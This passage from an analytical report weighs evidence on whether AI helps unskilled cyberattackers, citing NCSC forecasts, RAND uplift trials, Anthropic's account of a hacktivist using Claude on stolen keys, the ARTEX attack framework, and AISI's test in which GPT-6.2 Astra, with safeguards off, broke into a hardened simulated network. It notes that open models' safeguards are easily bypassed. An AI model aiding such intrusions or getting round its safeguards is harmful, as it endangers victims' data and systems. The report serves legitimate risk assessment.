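Whether Talos's conclusion contradicts the NCSC's table, which gave novices the highest rating, depends on how one measures a gain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI raises a novice's successes per 1,000 attempts from 1 to 20, and an expert's from 200 to 500. The novice improves by a larger factor, 20 compared with 2.5, but the expert gains more successes, 300 compared with 19, and is still 25 times as likely to succeed.

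The NCSC did not say whether it was rating improvement relative to the starting point or additional successes. Its phrase "from low base" suggests relative improvement, in which case both findings can be true. If it meant additional successes, Talos's examples count against the NCSC's ratings for malware and exploits, where it expected novices to gain more than organised criminals.

### Trials that compare people with and without AI

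Unlike the phishing experiments, a study of hacking tasks included a controlled comparison. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, commissioned the study from the research organisation RAND. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* reports that 157 people of differing skill took part between September 2025 and January 2026, half with AI tools and half without. Their challenges covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

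*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) summarises RAND's earlier work on uplift, which found that the gain from using AI was not statistically significant, so chance could explain it. Even with AI, people almost never completed the harder challenges.

This is the best evidence against a large uplift for novices, and it deserves more weight than any single break-in. But a trial with fewer than 80 people in each group, spread over several skill levels, could easily miss a moderate benefit, and tasks that nearly everyone fails can't show much difference between the groups. Participants also had to attempt the challenges they were given, whereas Amazon's attackers could abandon a difficult target and try hundreds of others, so someone who fails 95% of the time in a laboratory may do quite well on the open internet.

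Sperisen and colleagues at RAND later compared AI agents with humans and concluded that AI as of April 2026 made hacking abilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had, even to people with no special expertise. A novice's performance with an agent can differ from the agent's own, because the novice still has to choose a target and recognise a useful result. The OALABS attacker did both with vague prompts, so the difference looks fairly small for simple break-ins.

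Results from a hacking contest called NeuroGrid suggest, by contrast, that AI helps skilled people more. The contest ran for 72 hours on the training platform Hack The Box, with 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports that 120 teams with AI agents and 958 human-only teams attempted at least one challenge. Teams with AI completed up to 1.4 times as many tasks as human-only teams overall and up to 4.1 times as many among the elite, while less-skilled teams had weaker results, according to IT Brief New Zealand. That matches Talos's observation that expertise multiplies the benefit. But teams signed up as AI or human-only rather than being assigned at random, so those with AI may have differed from the rest to begin with.

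Smaller projects add little evidence on this point. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) followed a novice with no experience of security testing and reported that an AI agent made it easier to get started on contest problems. The study had no comparable learner working without AI, so the agent's help can't be separated from the effect of ordinary practice. In *Script Kiddie Uplift*, Che, Poveda and colleagues built eight tasks that a low-skilled attacker might realistically try and tested how far models from mid-2025 would assist. They didn't test how well a novice would use the output.

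### Hacktivists and hackers-for-hire

The people in the main cases so far were mostly after money. The one detailed hacktivist case from 2026 is in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). That spring, a French speaker working alone used Claude against European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. Anthropic tracked 42 targets and found that the person had broken into at least 14. The attacker took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes of databases, including details of party donors and members, and about 140,000 campaign-platform records that included users' political opinions. The attacker then built a site where visitors could search by name for people linked to the targeted movement.

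The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys to AI services, so the person did not have to pay for the AI. It is much less clear whether this person was a novice. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning low-level hacktivists into something like a state hacking group, but it doesn't document the person's earlier skills. The person had their own scanner for finding exposed keys, directed several agents at once, and used Claude to develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, the website software. They could equally well have been a competent programmer with a political grievance.

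Anthropic draws a much stronger conclusion than Talos, arguing that intent now distinguishes state-sponsored attackers from smaller groups more than sophistication does. But Anthropic chose its cases because they were notable and says they are not typical of misuse, while Talos's collection includes people whose projects barely worked. Looking only at the most successful users of a tool makes skill seem to matter less.

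The evidence on hackers-for-hire is even thinner. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes commercial spyware vendors who used Claude, and a consultant in Bamako who built a system that monitored roughly 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic believes the consultant worked with Mali's state intelligence service. The consultant was working for a client, but government-backed surveillance is very different from a novice breaking into email accounts for hire. Anthropic's report also covers two undergraduates in China whose group targeted about fifty organisations. One had been an intern at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking, so they were closer to trainee professionals than to unskilled attackers.

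There seems to be no public case of an unskilled hacker-for-hire using AI to break in for a paying client. Such people may well exist unnoticed, since clients pay partly for discretion and victims may never find out that someone has read their email. The NCSC included hackers-for-hire among the unskilled attackers AI helps, but as of summer 2026 the basis for this was more their resemblance to other novices than anything investigators had caught them doing.

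## Autumn 2026: ready-made attack tools and the NCSC's new warnings

In the cases up to summer 2026, unskilled attackers mostly improvised, giving vague instructions to coding agents made for programmers. From September, attackers increasingly used attack frameworks, software that directs AI agents through the stages of a break-in. Developers often write these frameworks for authorised security testing, in which an organisation lets people attack its systems to find weak points.

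A language model by itself only produces text. A framework connects it to ordinary security software, sets the order of work, records the model's findings, and returns each result so the model can choose the next step. Claude and Codex did much the same for the attacker in the OALABS case, but the companies behind them try to block misuse. A framework can also use an open model, which anyone can download and run without a company to refuse requests.

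ARTEX, which began as an open-source tool for security testing, was the framework that drew the most attention. It was withdrawn in October 2026, but people kept using the remaining copies. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, by the journalist Martin (2026), says that ARTEX was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission that month, and that the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The FBI also found that some intrusions took less than three hours. That leaves defenders little time to react, but it does not show how skilled the attackers were, since professionals also work faster with these tools.

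### Free software instead of a criminal market

In 2024 the NCSC was almost certain that capable groups would sell AI tools to "anyone willing to pay". As it predicted, tools did reach people who could not have built them. But much of the spread in autumn 2026 came from security software that anyone could copy for free, so novices did not need skilled criminals to supply them.

Martin reports that the NCSC attributes the low cost of these attacks largely to widely available frameworks, combined with either cheap, capable open models or illegal resellers of access to commercial ones. The resellers are a criminal market of roughly the kind the agency predicted, though they sell access to models rather than finished attacks.

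Free copies matter more to beginners than to gangs, because beginners no longer have to find and trust a criminal seller. Free software is also harder to suppress. Police can arrest the person who runs a paid service and shut it down, but withdrawing ARTEX did not affect the copies people already had.

This also weakens one argument from the forum research. Hughes and colleagues took the lack of tools or guides for sale as evidence that AI wasn't really helping beginners, but people have little reason to pay for something they can download.

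### Do the tools replace skill?

Some security firms say that intent is now enough to carry out an attack, and Anthropic made a similar argument about the hacktivist it caught in the spring. The NCSC was more restrained in its 24 November post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). It wrote that none of the weaknesses under attack were new, and that the AI agents' tools offer "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get. It credited the frameworks with speed, exhaustive searching, quick learning from failure and low cost.

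In the same post the agency said that ARTEX and five similar frameworks all contributed to "an uplift in capability". This is compatible with the first statement, which is about the security tools that the agents run, not the frameworks that run them. *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks* (Faisal, 2026) describes the tools as common, off-the-shelf security software. A novice could have downloaded such software years ago and still not known how to use it or understand the results. The "typical" attacker in the NCSC's sentence also may not be a novice.

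Persistence can also make up for a lack of skill. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company has 200 places where an attacker might get in, and each has a 2% chance of being open, independently of the others. A person who checks 20 at random has a 33% chance of finding at least one way in. An agent that checks all 200 has a 98% chance, using only techniques the person could also have used.

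An expert might do nearly as well with 20 checks by knowing which 20 to choose. A novice doesn't know which to choose, but no longer needs to if the software checks everything. This seems the best argument that frameworks help novices in particular, even if the NCSC is right that the frameworks contain nothing new.

Checking everything generates a lot of visible activity, however. The NCSC says the frameworks are easy to detect but warns that future ones may be stealthier. For now, a skilled attacker who knows how to avoid detection keeps an advantage over a beginner who lets the software run, at least against organisations that monitor their systems, which many do not.

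### Why a cheap attack is not proof of an unskilled attacker

The price of running a model does not include the expertise of the person directing it. If a skilled hacker spends three months refining a system that then attacks websites for $2 each, the $2 does not cover the hacker's skill or those three months of work. Similarly, Heiding and colleagues' cheap phishing emails depended on software the researchers had built.

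According to reports of one case in October, attackers breached more than 100 websites at low cost, but beginners could not have done the same. State-linked groups use the same frameworks as criminals, presumably because they also benefit from saving time and money. So an investigator who finds traces of ARTEX on a victim's network can learn how the attack was run, but very little about the attacker's identity.

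Low cost helps novices who are short of money. Whether they also need skill depends on how much the framework does on its own. The OALABS logs are better evidence of that than any price, because they record what the attacker typed.

### What the figures on volume can show

The NCSC's statements about the number of attacks changed quickly over the autumn. Software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, but *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported on 22 September that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. On 3 November the agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents over the coming months. At that point experts had still not seen a comparable rise in exploitation, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months* (Martin, 2026).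 Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September.

These reports may not conflict, because attacks that use AI can increase while the total stays level if existing attackers switch to new tools. The evidence may also have taken time to arrive, since organisations often discover and report break-ins late. The phrase "marked rise" comes with no number or baseline. Noisy frameworks are easier to recognise than a criminal asking a chatbot for advice, so the agency may be counting the most visible kind of AI use.

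According to Faisal, attackers in these incidents made automated attempts on organisations' internet-facing systems in quick succession. Some attempts caused downtime, and others gave attackers a foothold from which agents or people could continue. Where people took over, the later stages may still have needed skill.

The NCSC's yearly counts are more precise, but the latest ends too early, on 31 August 2026. According to The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026), the agency received 1,831 reports of attacks that year, of which 337 needed its support and 80 were nationally significant. Two years earlier, the NCSC had handled 430 incidents, up from 371 the year before.

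On these figures, serious incidents fell in the year that investigators documented several unskilled people using AI to break into companies. Nationally significant incidents fell even more steeply, by 61% from the previous review's 204, a figure that TechRound also gives. But TechRound reports Horne saying earlier in 2026 that the total had stayed "fairly steady", which is hard to reconcile with such a large drop. The agency may have changed what it counts as nationally significant, so the drop is weak evidence that the threat shrank.

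These counts would be a poor measure of attacks by novices even without that problem. A beginner who breaks into a small firm or a stranger's email account is unlikely to cause a nationally significant incident, and the victim may never tell the NCSC. The counts could therefore fall while such attacks rose.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). At that pace, a full month would bring about 1,600 reports, at least eight times the monthly level in spring. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI.

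A jump that large is unlikely to be ordinary variation. But the regulator counts organisations that report a breach, not the people responsible. If one person runs a framework against thousands of websites and gets into 100, that could produce 100 reports. Frameworks let each person make more attempts, so they would push up the count even if nobody new took up hacking. None of these figures measures how many attackers there are or how skilled they are, so they can't show that barriers have fallen for novices.

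### The NCSC's forecasts to 2028

In November 2026 the NCSC published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, its third assessment of what AI means for attackers, with projections to 2028. Its annual review, published on 3 November, also includes judgements about that period. In the chapter *The impact of AI on cyber threat*, the NCSC says AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency.

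The table lists that judgement alongside others the agency made in 2026. The percentages come from the probability yardstick, which the NCSC uses in its formal assessments but may not follow strictly in speeches and blog posts.

| Judgement | Probability | Who it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency | Highly likely (80–90%) | Attackers in general |
| Attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical UK infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely (80–90%) | Ransomware attackers of unstated skill |
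| China, Russia and other states will routinely use AI in cyber operations by 2028 | Highly likely (80–90%) | States |
| Attackers will use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale by 2028 | Likely (55–75%) | Attackers in general |

The second and third judgements come from The Next Web's account of the review, and the fourth comes from RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. None of the four is about novices in particular.

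The ransomware forecast is the most likely to mislead, because readers could easily take it as a prediction about amateurs with AI. An attack on a power or water company could come from an established gang that has added AI to its malware. As RUSI's title indicates, Horne attributes three-quarters of attacks on UK infrastructure to hostile states.

The fourth forecast describes attacks closer to what a novice might do, since exploiting published flaws in neglected systems takes less originality than finding new flaws. It is also the least certain of the four, although the attacks since September look like an early version of what it predicts.

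### A hardened test network falls to AI

On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which reports tests of three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. AISI spent five months building the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike AISI's earlier test networks, Zero Energy had no deliberate weak path, and it followed many defensive best practices. The models had to find their own way through, with their cyber safeguards switched off.

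The Next Web's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra beat the UK's hardest AI hacking test* (2026) gives the results:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour AISI had not seen in its test networks before. The FortiGate attackers Amazon described could not do this kind of repair work in early 2026.

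The median cost is also well below $439, the average price of access to a hacked organisation in 2026. However, the comparison favours the AI because the simulated network had no security staff. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) adds that the network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, and that a configuration mistake gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. AISI says the results don't show whether a model could avoid detection or cause harm in a live network, but it still calls them "a floor, not a ceiling".

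The NCSC responded the same day with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). According to KBY Technologies, the agency thought it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise some UK company networks, especially those below the government's security standards. The agency added that such attacks would probably be detectable, and that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation.

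AISI did not test novices, but the result matters for them because the models needed little from a person once a run had started. For now, novices lack a model this capable with its safeguards off, but that may change because open models are catching up. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports AISI's estimate that open models trail closed ones in cyber ability by four to seven months, down from six to ten, and that their safeguards are easy to bypass. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in mid-November 2026, so the same lag would bring an open equivalent between about March and June 2027. The NCSC likewise expects comparable ability to reach open models during 2027.

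### Was the 2025 forecast about automation wrong?

In May 2025 the NCSC judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" before 2027, meaning a probability of 25% to 35%. AI working alone compromised Zero Energy a few weeks before the end of 2026, but this was a test with nobody defending the network, and the forecast was about real attacks. Even one such attack would not show that the estimate was bad, because events with that probability happen fairly often.

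The word "advanced" matters more, because most of the known automated break-ins on real systems by the summer were simple. The Hephaestus toolkit that Cisco Talos found had carried out some of them. Martin reports that models from four large AI companies also got into real systems that summer during security tests, mostly by simple methods such as reusing exposed passwords.

AI has carried out simple attacks by itself on real victims, and a difficult one by itself in a laboratory. A fully automated advanced attack on a real, defended organisation would disprove the forecast, but there seems to be no public record of one, so the forecast may still hold as worded. Even so, it never offered much reassurance about novices, because they can do plenty of damage with simple attacks.

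### How much ordinary precautions still help

The NCSC wrote on 24 November that good security practice can prevent nearly everything it has seen. This fits its annual review, in which 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four familiar ways: attacks on public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of valid accounts, and attacks on remote-access services. A framework that searches for known weaknesses fails if the owner has fixed them all.

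In December, though, the agency asked organisations to patch internet-facing systems within hours instead of days, and to disconnect old systems that they can't patch or monitor. A bank can probably do that, but a school or small charity with one part-time technician may not be able to, and an unskilled attacker with a free tool has the best chance against organisations like these.

The agency is less certain whether defenders can use AI to keep up. In September David Chismon, its chief technology officer for architecture, said AI would probably help attackers more in the short term, because automated defences were not yet mature enough to rely on. The annual review says that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", who own their networks and can change them, but that keeping this advantage would require investment and clear direction. The government has put £60 million into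 the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents.

The assurance about good practice also covers only the attacks the NCSC had seen by late November, which used familiar weaknesses. Zero Energy followed many of the same practices, and two models got through it every time they finished a run. If open models reach that level in 2027, organisations that can safely ignore novices today may have to start worrying about them.
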